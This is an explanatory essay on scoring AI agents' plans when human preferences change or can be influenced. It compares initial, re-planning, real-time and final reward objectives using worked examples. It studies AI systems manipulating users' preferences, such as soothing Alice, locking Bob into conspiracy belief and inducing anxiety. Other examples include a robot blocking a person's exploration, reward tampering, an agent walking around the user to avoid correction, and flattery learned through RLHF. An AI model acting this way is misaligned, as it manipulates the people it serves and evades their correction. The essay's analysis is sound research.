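# Whose Preferences, and When: Scoring an AI Agent's Plans by Initial, Current or Future Reward Functions

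## The question and the model used to state it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people want them to. They usually express what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step of the system's behaviour, and train the system to maximise the total. This method treats the reward function as fixed, but people's preferences change, and an assistant that talks to someone every day can change them. A designer therefore has to decide whether to score the assistant's behaviour by the preferences the person held at the start, those they hold at each step, or those they come to hold later.

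Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) introduce the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food, so the assistant can't follow one of her requests without disobeying the other.

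In a worse version of the story, the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than steadily encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt, truly satisfied. The Alice who made the first request might be horrified by this outcome and call it manipulation.

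This looks a little like voting, with early Alice and late Alice as the voters. Unlike an official running an ordinary election, though, the assistant can turn one voter into the other.

### From one reward function to a family of them

Researchers usually describe step-by-step decisions with a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every situation. An episode is one bounded run of interaction, such as a month of Alice's meals. The horizon, H, is the number of future steps that count when designers optimize the agent's behaviour, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over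 those steps. The horizon is as long as the episode if the agent plans once for the whole episode, but it can be shorter if the agent replans at every step, in which case it moves forward with each step.

The extension that Carroll and colleagues propose is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five components:

- S, the states of the world, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
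- Θ, the preference states the person could be in. A preference state θ is everything about a person at a moment that fixes how they would score the agent's behaviour. (The paper's own term is "cognitive state".)
- A, the agent's actions, such as ordering, refusing or reassuring.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition function, which gives the probability of the next world state and the next preference state together. Influence enters the model here, since the next preference state can depend on what the agent does.
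- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each preference state.

In a DR-MDP, different reward functions in the family can assign different rewards to the same step. Each reward function also covers steps that occur while the person is in another preference state. Alice's first request depended on this, because while resolute she had a view about what should happen when she was not.

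The formal analysis assumes that the reward functions, and the way they change, are known. For practical use, Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would produce if someone ran it on that person now. (Reward learning means fitting a reward function to people's choices, ratings or behaviour.) Running the technique on the same person twice, eighty years apart, would almost certainly give different results. The analysis includes only preference states that some policy could bring about, so it leaves out the perfectly informed ideal selves that some philosophers appeal to.

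The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that talk of changing tastes mostly disguises a failure of analysis, and that stable tastes under changing circumstances explain behaviour better. Each person may therefore have one true reward function that only appears to change. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, but argue that even if a true function exists, designers will still be working with reward functions that appear to change, because no known technique recovers the true one from the inconsistent feedback people give.

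### Bob and normative ambiguity

The rest of this discussion uses a smaller example than Alice's. An AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is in his "influenced" preference state if it showed him the content and his "natural" one if it did nothing. The world has a single state, so only Bob's preferences vary.

| Who scores the step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
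|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies at every step, whether Bob is natural or influenced at the time. Natural Bob gives −100 to showing conspiracy content even at steps where Bob has already become a believer. Influenced Bob wants the content to continue even if he stops believing.

Over ten steps, a policy of always doing nothing totals 100 by natural Bob's reward function and −1,000 by influenced Bob's. A policy of always showing the content totals −1,000 and 1,000, respectively. Each policy is the best possible by one reward function and the worst possible by the other. This is a case of normative ambiguity, meaning that no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. A change in Bob's reward function is not enough to create this ambiguity. If influenced Bob also scored doing nothing above showing the content,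 always doing nothing would be best by both functions, and the designer could choose it without favoring either.

Most readers will side with natural Bob, but little of that verdict comes from the table. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a different story, in which Diana lies tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge −100, while energized Diana scores it 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it. Many people will now lean towards energized Diana, or at least hesitate. Because the mathematics is identical, the difference must come from what people think about conspiracy theories, exercise and acceptable ways of changing someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model is incomplete because it omits such things, but they doubt that anyone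 could elicit everything relevant from a person and put it into numbers.

### Why putting preferences into the state does not settle the matter

An engineer may reply that Bob's preferences are just one more fact about the world. On this view, we can include θ in the state and write a single reward function that depends on it, and the problem is an ordinary MDP again.

Carroll and colleagues prove that for any way of scoring a whole course of events, there is an ordinary MDP with the same best policies. In their construction, the state records the entire history, and the only reward comes at the last step and equals the score of the whole course. But somebody must choose the scoring rule first. That includes choosing a number for "conspiracy content, shown to Bob while he is influenced", for which the table lists two candidates, −100 and 100.

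Entering 100 because Bob is influenced at that step is a substantive choice to score each step by the preferences held at that step, even though it feels like reading off the answer. The notation also allows another choice, because the enlarged state includes Bob's preferences both before and after the step, and these can give the step different scores.

### The no-action baseline and the influence incentive

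Saying that an agent influenced somebody requires a baseline for comparison. The DR-MDP analysis uses the probability distribution over sequences of preference states under a policy that always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective, meaning a rule for scoring whole courses of events, creates an influence incentive if every best policy under it influences the person. If several policies tie for best and one of them leaves this distribution unchanged, there is no incentive in this sense.

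Bob starts out natural and stays that way on the baseline. Optimizing natural Bob's reward function also leaves him natural, so it creates no influence incentive, but optimizing influenced Bob's reward function does create one because it converts him at the first opportunity.

The baseline is easy to define for Bob but hard to define for a real product such as a news feed, where it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. Researchers studying social media have compared recommendation algorithms with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other algorithms and no platform at all. How much influence they find will depend on which baseline they choose. Carroll and colleagues treat the baseline as an assumption that helps theoretical analysis, and add that designers have more reason to be careful where it is especially hard to specify.

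Their definition of an influence incentive is deliberately broad enough to include side effects. For example, if an objective rewards an agent only for behaving unpredictably, the best policy is to act at random. If random behaviour happens to change the user's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though those preferences do not affect the score.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a narrower definition, using causal diagrams of decision problems in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable only if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. Roughly, the test is whether the score would differ if the agent's decision could affect that variable separately from everything else it affects. If a recommender system is rewarded for clicks, the diagram has a path from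 the posts it shows, through the user's changed opinions, to the clicks, so the incentive can arise. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. This removes the incentive because the path to the reward no longer runs through the changed opinions.

The posts may still change the user's opinions, so under the broader definition an influence incentive can survive the redesign. The narrow definition is useful for identifying systems that gain by changing people, and the broad one for identifying objectives whose successful pursuit will change people, whether or not the system gains from it. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broad definition because they reject the assumption that accidental influence is generally milder.

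Neither definition implies harm. A tutor or therapy chatbot fails if it leaves everyone exactly as the baseline would have. Manipulation is narrower, and here it means influence that bypasses a person's own judgement, or that they would reject if they saw it plainly.

### Preferences, beliefs and moods

Alice's order for fast food could have several explanations. She may have learned that her doctor misread the test results, so that her beliefs have changed but she cares about her health as much as ever. She may be very hungry and regret the order in an hour. Or she may have stopped caring about her health. An assistant has reason to treat these cases differently, but it receives the same request in each.

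The preference state θ covers them all, since each affects how she would score the assistant's behaviour at that moment. Carroll and colleagues think changes of belief, bodily urges and satiation (not wanting breakfast straight after breakfast) should generally not count as changes in a person's reward function. They still combine them all in θ because reward learning doesn't distinguish between them. It can infer a preference for misleading headlines from a click on one, and a wish to lose from a weak chess player's moves.

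Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a person's false belief can lead a learning method to infer the wrong goal. A person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and compares two short clips of its movement. In one, the robot moves left to the edge of the grid. The person prefers this clip because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that the robot would reappear on the right, near the treasure. Suppose the learning method assumes that people judge each action by how well it would work out in the real environment. Because the real grid does not wrap around, the method can explain the choice only by inferring that the left edge is itself rewarding.

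Their remedy models each choice as the sum of the reward earned during the clip and the person's own estimate of the reward still to come when it ends. This puts the mistaken belief in the estimate and keeps the goal in the reward function. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers the right goal even when the beliefs are wrong, under two axioms about how the person's choices relate to their long-run preferences. One of those axioms is that a single fixed reward function expresses what the person wants. The result therefore offers a way to separate belief from preference when preferences don't change, but Alice's assistant also needs to handle preferences that do.

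There is evidence that people mix their beliefs with their wishes when they give feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare samples of an AI system's behaviour and developers train the system towards the behaviour those people prefer. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long one away from it, and which road a person prefers should depend on how well they think the car drives. In a study with human participants, priming people with different ideas of an agent's abilities shifted their stated preferences by a statistically significant amount. A change in someone's answers may therefore reflect a new opinion of the agent rather than a new wish. The study concerns beliefs about the agent's competence, so it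 provides little evidence of how often this happens with beliefs about health or politics.

The model could represent beliefs separately from preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the person a belief state and a preference state, both of which change as the person and the AI system interact. They point out that the system observes neither state directly and has to infer both from what the person says and does. The designer would still have to choose a scoring rule. If an assistant can raise its score by giving Alice false beliefs about her health, the designer will want to score its behaviour as Alice would if her beliefs were correct, which is again a decision about which evaluation counts.

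### Where change comes from, and what can go wrong

Preferences can change through learning, drift or the agent's own influence. People learn what they like by trying things. They also often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, according to psychology research recounted by Kanwal and Tran. Drift comes with age, changing social norms or simply time, as when someone plans to wait for a larger reward but takes the smaller one once it is close at hand. It can occur even while a developer is measuring preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, although the standard methods treat each label as independent. The three sources are hard to tell apart in a real conversation, because an assistant that explains something well is influencing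 a person by helping them learn.

Three risks follow, all present in Alice's case. The first is staleness, meaning that the assistant may serve preferences she no longer holds. For example, she may have thought it over and decided that one burger a week is worth it, while the assistant keeps refusing. Personalized assistants have this problem too, even with a detailed picture of the user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that they target the preferences they have currently inferred, and so fail to account for later changes in the user or in society.

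In the version where the assistant soothes her, the risk is manipulation. The assistant satisfies her later preferences, which are real, but she has them because they were easier to satisfy.

The remaining risk is paternalism, which means overriding what a person wants now in favor of what someone else, or another of the person's own selves, considers better. The trainer who keeps nudging tired Diana runs this risk even if energized Diana will be grateful. Alice's assistant also runs it if it refuses the burger, although Alice herself authorized the refusal. That makes her case harder than ordinary paternalism and is one reason philosophers disagree about which self's preferences count.

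### Four objectives

An objective for a DR-MDP has to specify which preference state is used to score each step. Four ways of doing this get most of the attention. Below, θ_0 is the person's preference state when the episode begins, θ_t is the state at step t, and θ_H is the state at the end.

| Objective | How it scores the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Initial-reward | Every step by θ_0 |
| Re-planning | At each step t, the whole planned future by θ_t; the agent takes one action, then plans afresh |
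| Real-time-reward | Each step t by θ_t, with foresight of how the person's preferences will change |
| Final-reward | Every step by θ_H |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him conspiracy content at three consecutive steps. The initial-reward objective uses natural Bob's rewards throughout, for a total of −300. The real-time-reward objective uses natural Bob's reward for the first step and influenced Bob's for the other two, for a total of 100. The final-reward objective uses influenced Bob's rewards throughout, for a total of 300. The re-planning objective doesn't assign a single total to a completed sequence, because the rewards used for planning can change at every step. At the first step, the system would plan with natural Bob's rewards, which give three showings a total of −300. If Bob ever became influenced, it would plan with influenced Bob's rewards from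 then on.

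## Scoring the whole plan by the preferences held at the start

The initial-reward objective fixes the scoring rule at the moment the episode begins. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R_θ₀(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_θ₀(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_θ₀(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

Since the sum doesn't include later preferences, the agent seems to gain nothing by changing them. Soothing Alice into contentment would gain her assistant nothing, because each burger gets the score she would have given it on the first day.

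If Bob starts in his natural state, the objective favors doing nothing, as hoped. Over five steps, doing nothing scores 50 and showing him conspiracy content at every step scores −500. Mixed plans also score lower than doing nothing, because each showing replaces a 10 with a −100 and no later step can make up the loss.

If Bob is already influenced when the episode begins, the same calculation gives 500 for showing the content throughout and −500 for doing nothing. Changing only the starting point reverses the agent's best behaviour. Diana's personal trainer likewise never nudges her if the episode starts while she is tired, but nudges her even when she is tired if it starts while she is energized. A designer who adopts this objective therefore trusts that the person was in a good state to judge at the start of the episode.

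### Staleness

Preferences can also go out of date without the agent causing the change. Suppose an assistant chooses Erin's dinner for ten days. She starts out loving spicy food, but after the fourth day she prefers mild food, whatever the assistant serves. Each dinner is worth 10 to her if it is the kind she likes at the time, and −5 if it is the other kind.

Serving spicy food on all ten days scores 100 by Erin's starting reward function, so the assistant does that. By the preferences she holds on each day, this plan scores only 10, because she has four good dinners and six bad ones. Switching to mild food on the fifth day would have scored 100 by those preferences. The initial-reward plan's score is 90 lower, or 15 for each day from the fifth on, and over thirty days the loss would reach 390. Even if the assistant knows that her taste is about to change, it still serves spicy food on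 day eight, because the starting reward function gives a mild dinner −5 on that day too.

No policy in this example can change how Erin's tastes develop, so no objective can create an influence incentive. A developer who checked only for influence incentives would find nothing wrong.

Erin might well have said on the first day, "Give me whatever I like at the time." A reward function in a DR-MDP can't express that wish directly, because it depends on the state of the world and the agent's action, not on her preferences when she eats. Carroll and colleagues allow that it could do so if the world state held enough information to reveal her current preferences, such as a record of her complaints. The starting reward function would then keep up with her tastes, but this brings back the original worry that the agent may be able to raise its score by giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy.

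Common training methods for language models carry a similar risk. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, these methods fix the alignment signal when developers collect people's judgements, and the signal doesn't update automatically once the model is in use. Kanwal and Tran warn that aligning a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. This could happen on the first day if the snapshot captured a passing mood.

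However, a person's earlier answers can still be the right ones to use after their answers change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns people's moral judgements about allocating kidneys, argues that the right response depends on why the answers changed. If the person has stopped weighing all the information in each case, a developer could reasonably use the judgements the person made while still deliberating. If the person's views were still forming, it may be better to wait and use the later judgements.

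### Lock-in

Erin's assistant ignored the change in her taste, but an agent with more influence might prevent such a change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie. Its developers learn a reward function from his current preferences, then train the chatbot in simulated conversations to score well by that function over the long run. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them, and enough encouragement may stop him from ever doing so.

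They call this "reward lock-in", adapting a term that writers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill have used for the possibility of advanced AI fixing a whole society's values. Here the lock-in applies to one person during their dealings with one system. The two kinds of lock-in could overlap if the system were used across society for a long time.

If Bob starts out influenced, doing nothing would return him to his natural state at the next step. The best policy under this objective keeps showing him the content, so he stays influenced. The objective therefore creates an influence incentive here, although it did not when he started out natural.

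Suppose Bob has a small chance at each step of losing his belief despite the content, and he has lost it by the third of five steps. He now wants the agent to leave him alone, but the agent still uses the reward function he started with, which is influenced Bob's. It shows him the content, and by the fourth step he believes again. Over the last three steps, the agent scores 300 by influenced Bob's reward function and −300 by natural Bob's. Leaving him alone would have scored 30 by natural Bob's.

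The agent can also keep a person from discovering a preference. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game used to test AI, in which a robot and a human player make onion soup. The human can put onions into pots or fetch plates and deliver the finished soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The human also enjoys the tasks themselves, by an amount that depends on a number θ between 0 and 1. Each onion they place is worth an extra θ to them, and each plate they deliver an extra 1 − θ.

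Doing a task makes the human like it more. Placing an onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway towards 0. Suppose the human starts at θ = 0, caring only about points and plates, and wanders into a corner of the kitchen where there are onions. Nothing there interests them, but on the way back they could easily drop an onion into a pot and help the team's score. If they do, θ rises to ½, and they begin to enjoy working with onions and prefer a division of labour in which they deliver fewer plates.

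The starting reward function assigns no value to the human's new enjoyment of onions and counts the missing plates as a loss. The robot therefore has a reason to block the human from picking up the onion or reaching the pot. Its best policy may be to stop the human from trying things and finding out what they like.

In this thought experiment, the point values limit when blocking the onion is worthwhile. A soup is worth 25 points, while each plate the human delivers is worth only one extra point under the human's starting preferences. If blocking the onion lost the team a whole soup, the robot would have to preserve more than 25 plate deliveries to come out ahead. Blocking makes most sense if the onion would have brought only a small gain or if much of the game is left.

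### Influence away from the starting preferences

An agent that serves the starting preferences may end up changing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

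Without the assistant's help, Derek stays ambitious and writes nothing. His starting reward function assigns a high value to his being a poet, so the best policy under the initial-reward objective is to push him into becoming one. He cannot become a poet without his preferences changing, and once they change he gives every step −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the plan is still scored by his starting reward function.

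In their second example, which they admit is rather implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. His AI system can raise the target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, after which he drinks two. His score under his starting reward function then rises from −1 to 0. Under his new reward function, drinking two units a day scores −5, because he is missing his new target and worrying about it.

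The plan that scores best by a person's initial preferences can be arbitrarily bad by their later ones. If Derek becomes a poet after the first of twenty steps, he then gives each of the remaining nineteen steps −10, for a total of −190. The initial-reward objective doesn't include those later scores, so changing each −10 to −1,000 lowers the total to −19,000 without changing the assistant's best policy.

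A defender of the objective could reply that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. That is a fair point about Derek, and philosophers disagree about how much authority such an ambition should have. Carroll and colleagues respond that it still seems wrong for an AI system to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for a goal they no longer have. Their objection is stronger for the man with the water, who never agreed to be made anxious.

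### What is left of the rationale

The initial-reward objective removes one reason for influencing people. The agent can't raise its score by changing a person's preferences, because the plan is always scored by the preferences they held at the start. That incentive led Alice's assistant to soothe her, and removing it is a gain. Carroll and colleagues describe this as removing "direct" influence incentives.

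Scoring the whole plan by the initial preferences still allows influence as a side effect. The agent shows Bob conspiracy content because his starting reward function gives 100 to showing it. His belief returns as a result, though this adds nothing to the score. Farquhar and coauthors formalized the assumption that such accidental influence is milder than deliberate influence. Carroll and colleagues doubt this because the assumption didn't appear to hold in a recommender system that Farquhar and coauthors simulated.

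The kitchen and water examples are also exceptions to the idea that the agent gains nothing by changing or preserving what a person wants. People act on their preferences, and what they do changes the world that the starting reward function scores. The robot benefits if the human goes on preferring plates, because the human will then deliver more of them. The AI system gets the man to drink two units by raising his target. By Everitt and colleagues' narrower test, these are incentives to control preferences, not side effects. Fixing the reward function at the start stops the agent from gaining by changing how the person judges outcomes, but it can still gain from the way a person's preferences affect their behavior.

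### Retraining the reward function

An obvious remedy is to remeasure the person's preferences periodically and restart the objective with the new reward function. If the developers remeasure Erin's preferences after the fifth day, the assistant serves her one wrong dinner instead of six, and the loss drops from 90 to 15. Remeasuring would also help Derek, since the assistant would learn that he now hates being a poet and would stop encouraging him.

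Asking people again what they want may do little for someone who is locked in. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a person may repeat that they want to stay as they are. If developers ask influenced Bob what he wants, he asks for more conspiracy content, so the new reward function is the same as the old one. The same problem arises in the kitchen example, because a player who has never placed an onion still cares only about plates.

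Retraining could free Bob if it used preferences measured during a lapse in his belief. Suppose he has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, and the agent always restores his belief by the next step. A developer who measures his preferences once a month will find him influenced about 99 times out of 100, and will wait more than eight years, on average, to find him in his natural state. Until then, every measurement will seem to confirm that the system is giving Bob what he wants.

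## Planning afresh at each step by current preferences

A developer who remeasured a person's preferences at every step, instead of once a month, would be using the re-planning objective. At step t, the agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + R_θt(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, s_{t+2}) + … + R_θt(s_{t+H−1}, a_{t+H−1}, s_{t+H}).

It takes the first action of that plan and discards the rest. At step t + 1 it makes a new plan by the same formula, with θ_{t+1} in place of θ_t throughout.

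Under the real-time-reward objective, the subscript changes from one term to the next, so an action that changes the person also changes how later steps are scored. Re-planning scores the whole plan by the person's current preferences, which the agent's present actions can't alter.

This is enough for Erin, whose taste turns from spicy food to mild after the fourth day. On each of the first four days, the assistant plans only spicy dinners. It switches to mild food on the fifth, so she never gets a dinner she dislikes.

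### Planning depth and episode length

Under the initial-reward objective, the horizon H was the length of the episode. Here H is the planning depth, the number of steps the agent looks ahead each time it plans, and the interaction can go on indefinitely.

Carroll and colleagues separate the effect of replanning from the effect of changing reward functions with an agent that can either stay where it is or leave for good. Suppose staying earns 1 at each step, while leaving earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. An agent that plans a ten-step episode stays nine times and leaves on the last step, for a total of 11. An agent that replans at every step, looking ten steps ahead, also puts leaving at the end of its plan, but that end moves one step later each time it replans, so it never leaves. If it looks only one step ahead, it compares 2 with 1 and leaves immediately. The reward function never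 changes in this example, so replanning alone accounts for the difference.

When preferences change, the two readings of H give different objectives. According to Carroll and colleagues, the initial-reward objective becomes re-planning when H is a planning depth, with each step treated as the start of a new episode.

### Rocks and diamonds

The idea comes from work on preventing AI agents from tampering with their rewards. The program that computes an agent's reward usually runs on a computer near the agent, and a capable enough agent could get more reward by altering that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) traces one solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. He had the agent simulate possible futures and score them with its current reward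 function. The agent then gains nothing by sabotaging the reward function, because it doesn't use the sabotaged version to compare its plans.

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. An earlier paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), describes it as scoring futures by "the current or initial reward function". The current and initial functions are the same at the first step but can differ at any later step.

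The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object in the goal area is worth +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings reward rocks and not diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the settings change to what the user intended. The agent can also flip either setting by stepping on the square that holds it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent sets both to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

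An agent that plans by its current settings doesn't gain by flipping them in this way, but it may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive the correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency. It can also arise when the reward function is fixed. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) showed that some common ways of giving less weight to later rewards cause an agent to change its plan as time passes, sometimes with very poor results.

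An agent that foresees that its objective will change has reason to preserve the current one, because its later actions will otherwise serve a different objective. An agent that plans as if it would always act by its current reward function has no such reason. On the grid, the first agent walks around the user and gathers rocks, while the second gathers diamonds as intended.

The re-planning objective is the version that ignores future changes to the reward function. It succeeds on the grid partly because a wall stands on one side of the agent's starting square and the user's square lies on the direct way out. The agent has no reason to avoid the user or to look for the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on collecting rocks.

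Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two versions depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. The training algorithm may determine which version results without anyone noticing. They cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values an action by assuming the best possible action will follow, tends to produce agents that ignore changes to the reward function. Some variants of SARSA, which values an action by what the agent actually does next, may produce agents that take those changes into account.

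### Why a person is harder than a program

Everitt and colleagues show that the ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if each reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function is "private". A private reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A computer program can come close to this, but a person's preferences can't, because people act on them.

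In Carroll and colleagues' example, the man always drinks one unit of water less than his target. Under the initial-reward objective, the AI system has nothing more to gain once it has raised his target from two units to three, so that he drinks two. A re-planning system then adopts his new wish to drink three units, which it can satisfy by raising his target to four. Their table lists this as the best policy under the reward function of a man who aims for three. Four is the highest target in the example, but without that limit the same reasoning would apply again at every step.

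### Derek and Bob again

Derek's assistant still pushes him into becoming a poet, because he wants to be one when it makes its first plan. It stops once he hates being a poet, instead of keeping him at it until the end of the episode. But if his ambition came back after he gave up writing, the assistant would push him into poetry again.

Bob gains less from re-planning. The agent leaves him alone while he is natural and shows him conspiracy content while he is influenced, because his reward function at the time favors it. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern for Diana, whose trainer never nudges her while she is tired but keeps nudging her once she is energized.

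The difference between the objectives is easier to see when Bob's belief can also change by chance. Suppose that at each step he has a 1% chance of losing the belief even when the agent shows him the content, and a 1% chance of picking it up from a friend when the agent does nothing. An initial-reward agent that starts with natural Bob always does nothing, so he is influenced about 1% of the time. If it starts with influenced Bob, it always shows him the content, and he is influenced about 99% of the time. The re-planning agent prolongs whichever state Bob is in, and over a long period he spends about half his time in each.

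This is an improvement for a man who starts out influenced, since a single lapse frees him from the content until he is next influenced by accident. It is much worse for a man who starts out natural. Without the agent, a belief he picked up during an evening with a persuasive friend would have worn off by the next step, but the agent makes it last a hundred steps on average.

### Changes the agent could have predicted

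Replanning corrects a plan only after the person has changed, which may be too late. Suppose Erin's assistant has to choose a ten-day meal plan on the first day. It can order ten spicy dinners that can't be exchanged, or choose a flexible plan that lets it pick the dinner each day but makes every dinner worth 1 point less. As before, a dinner is otherwise worth 10 points if it is the kind she likes and −5 if it is the other kind.

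| Meal plan | Value by Erin's preferences on day one | Value by her preferences each day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten spicy dinners | 100 | 10 |
| Flexible | 90 | 90 |

In the first column, the assistant is assumed to serve spicy food under either plan, as it expects to when it plans by her current taste. The assistant therefore orders the ten spicy dinners, even if it knows that she will want mild food from the fifth day. On that day it makes a new plan but has no mild food to serve. She loses 80 points as a result, and measuring her preferences more often would not have prevented this.

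She is no better off if the assistant foresees its own later behaviour but still scores plans by her current taste. It would predict that under the flexible plan it will serve mild food on the last six days. By her day-one preferences, those dinners are worth −6 each, so the whole flexible plan is worth 36 − 36 = 0. This gives the assistant a stronger reason to order the spicy dinners, because they stop it from following her new taste.

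*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) distinguishes two ways of handling such conflicts. A "pre-committer" settles on the plan that is best at the start, much as the initial-reward objective does. A "sophisticated" agent looks for an equilibrium among its present and later selves, so that its plan allows for what they will do. The re-planning agent does neither, since it expects to follow its current plan but abandons it when the person's preferences change. Erin needs the assistant to score the later dinners by her later taste, and neither pre-commitment nor sophistication provides that.

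Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the ignoring agent's lack of "proactive anticipation" is a weakness. One alternative they discuss is an agent that treats the user's corrections as evidence about a single intended reward function, which it tries to learn. On the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the correction is trustworthy. While it is unsure what it will learn, it can keep several options open, which may also make it more careful about side effects.

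This suits a user who wanted diamonds all along better than it suits Erin, who did like spicy food on the first day. The method is also risky because an agent seeking information might question the user forcefully, and it will ignore any correction it wrongly judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns the intended reward function but ignores the possibility that the user will change the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could then switch the agent back to following its current reward function.

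### Looking one step ahead

With a planning depth of one, the sum has a single term, R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which is the myopic objective. Re-planning and the real-time-reward objective both reduce to it at this depth, since they can differ only in how they score later steps. The myopic objective is appealing because an agent that ignores future rewards can't gain from changing what someone will want later.

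Planning this way can still change people by accident. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and both options then score lower. Suppose a trusting user scores clickbait 10 and news 8, a disillusioned user scores clickbait 1 and news 4, and lost trust never returns. The myopic system compares 10 with 8 and shows clickbait. The user becomes disillusioned, so the system shows news from then on. Over ten steps the user's scores total 46, while showing news throughout would have given 80.

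Greater planning depth does not fix this for the re-planning agent, because it scores all ten steps of its plan by the trusting user's preferences. By those preferences, ten pieces of clickbait are worth 100 and ten pieces of news are worth 80. Carroll and colleagues also find that a re-planning system shows clickbait to a trusting user at any planning depth. Greater depth does help a system that scores each step by the user's preferences at that step. A depth of two is enough, since clickbait followed by news earns 14 and news followed by clickbait earns 18.

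The result would be different if disillusioned users stayed away instead of just enjoying the content less. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models users who may open an app less often when dissatisfied, unlike classical models, which assume a captive audience. Suppose each piece of clickbait causes the user to skip the next visit. Over ten possible visits, showing only clickbait then earns 50, even by the trusting user's preferences, and showing only news earns 80. The myopic system still shows clickbait, but a re-planning agent that looks ten steps ahead will now show news, because a missed visit is a change in the world that the agent can score by current preferences.

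Carroll and colleagues also view standard RLHF for chatbots as myopic if a step is one reply, because it trains the model to earn approval for its next reply rather than for the whole conversation. Using such a model over many replies amounts to re-planning with a depth of one. The model can still learn to infer something about the user's state of mind and adjust its answer to please them, since flattery can earn approval within a single reply.

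Some systems that look myopic in fact optimize for later outcomes too. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but the predicted watch time depended on everything the user would see afterwards. When a developer deploys such a system, records how long people watch, and retrains the predictor on the results, each round improves the policy using the outcomes of the previous one. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. They add that prediction errors, changing conditions and the extra filtering in real recommenders may weaken the effect, and that nobody has yet studied by how much.

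## Scoring each step by the preferences held at that step

A recommender that plans for a whole session usually takes its reward from what the user does at each moment. A click on the fifth video counts because the user wanted to click at that point, whatever they thought of such videos an hour earlier. Carroll and colleagues conclude that these systems implicitly optimize the real-time-reward objective, which favors the policy with the highest expected value of

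R_θ₀(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_θ₁(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H).

Each term uses the preferences the person holds at that step, and the agent plans with a forecast of how those preferences will change.

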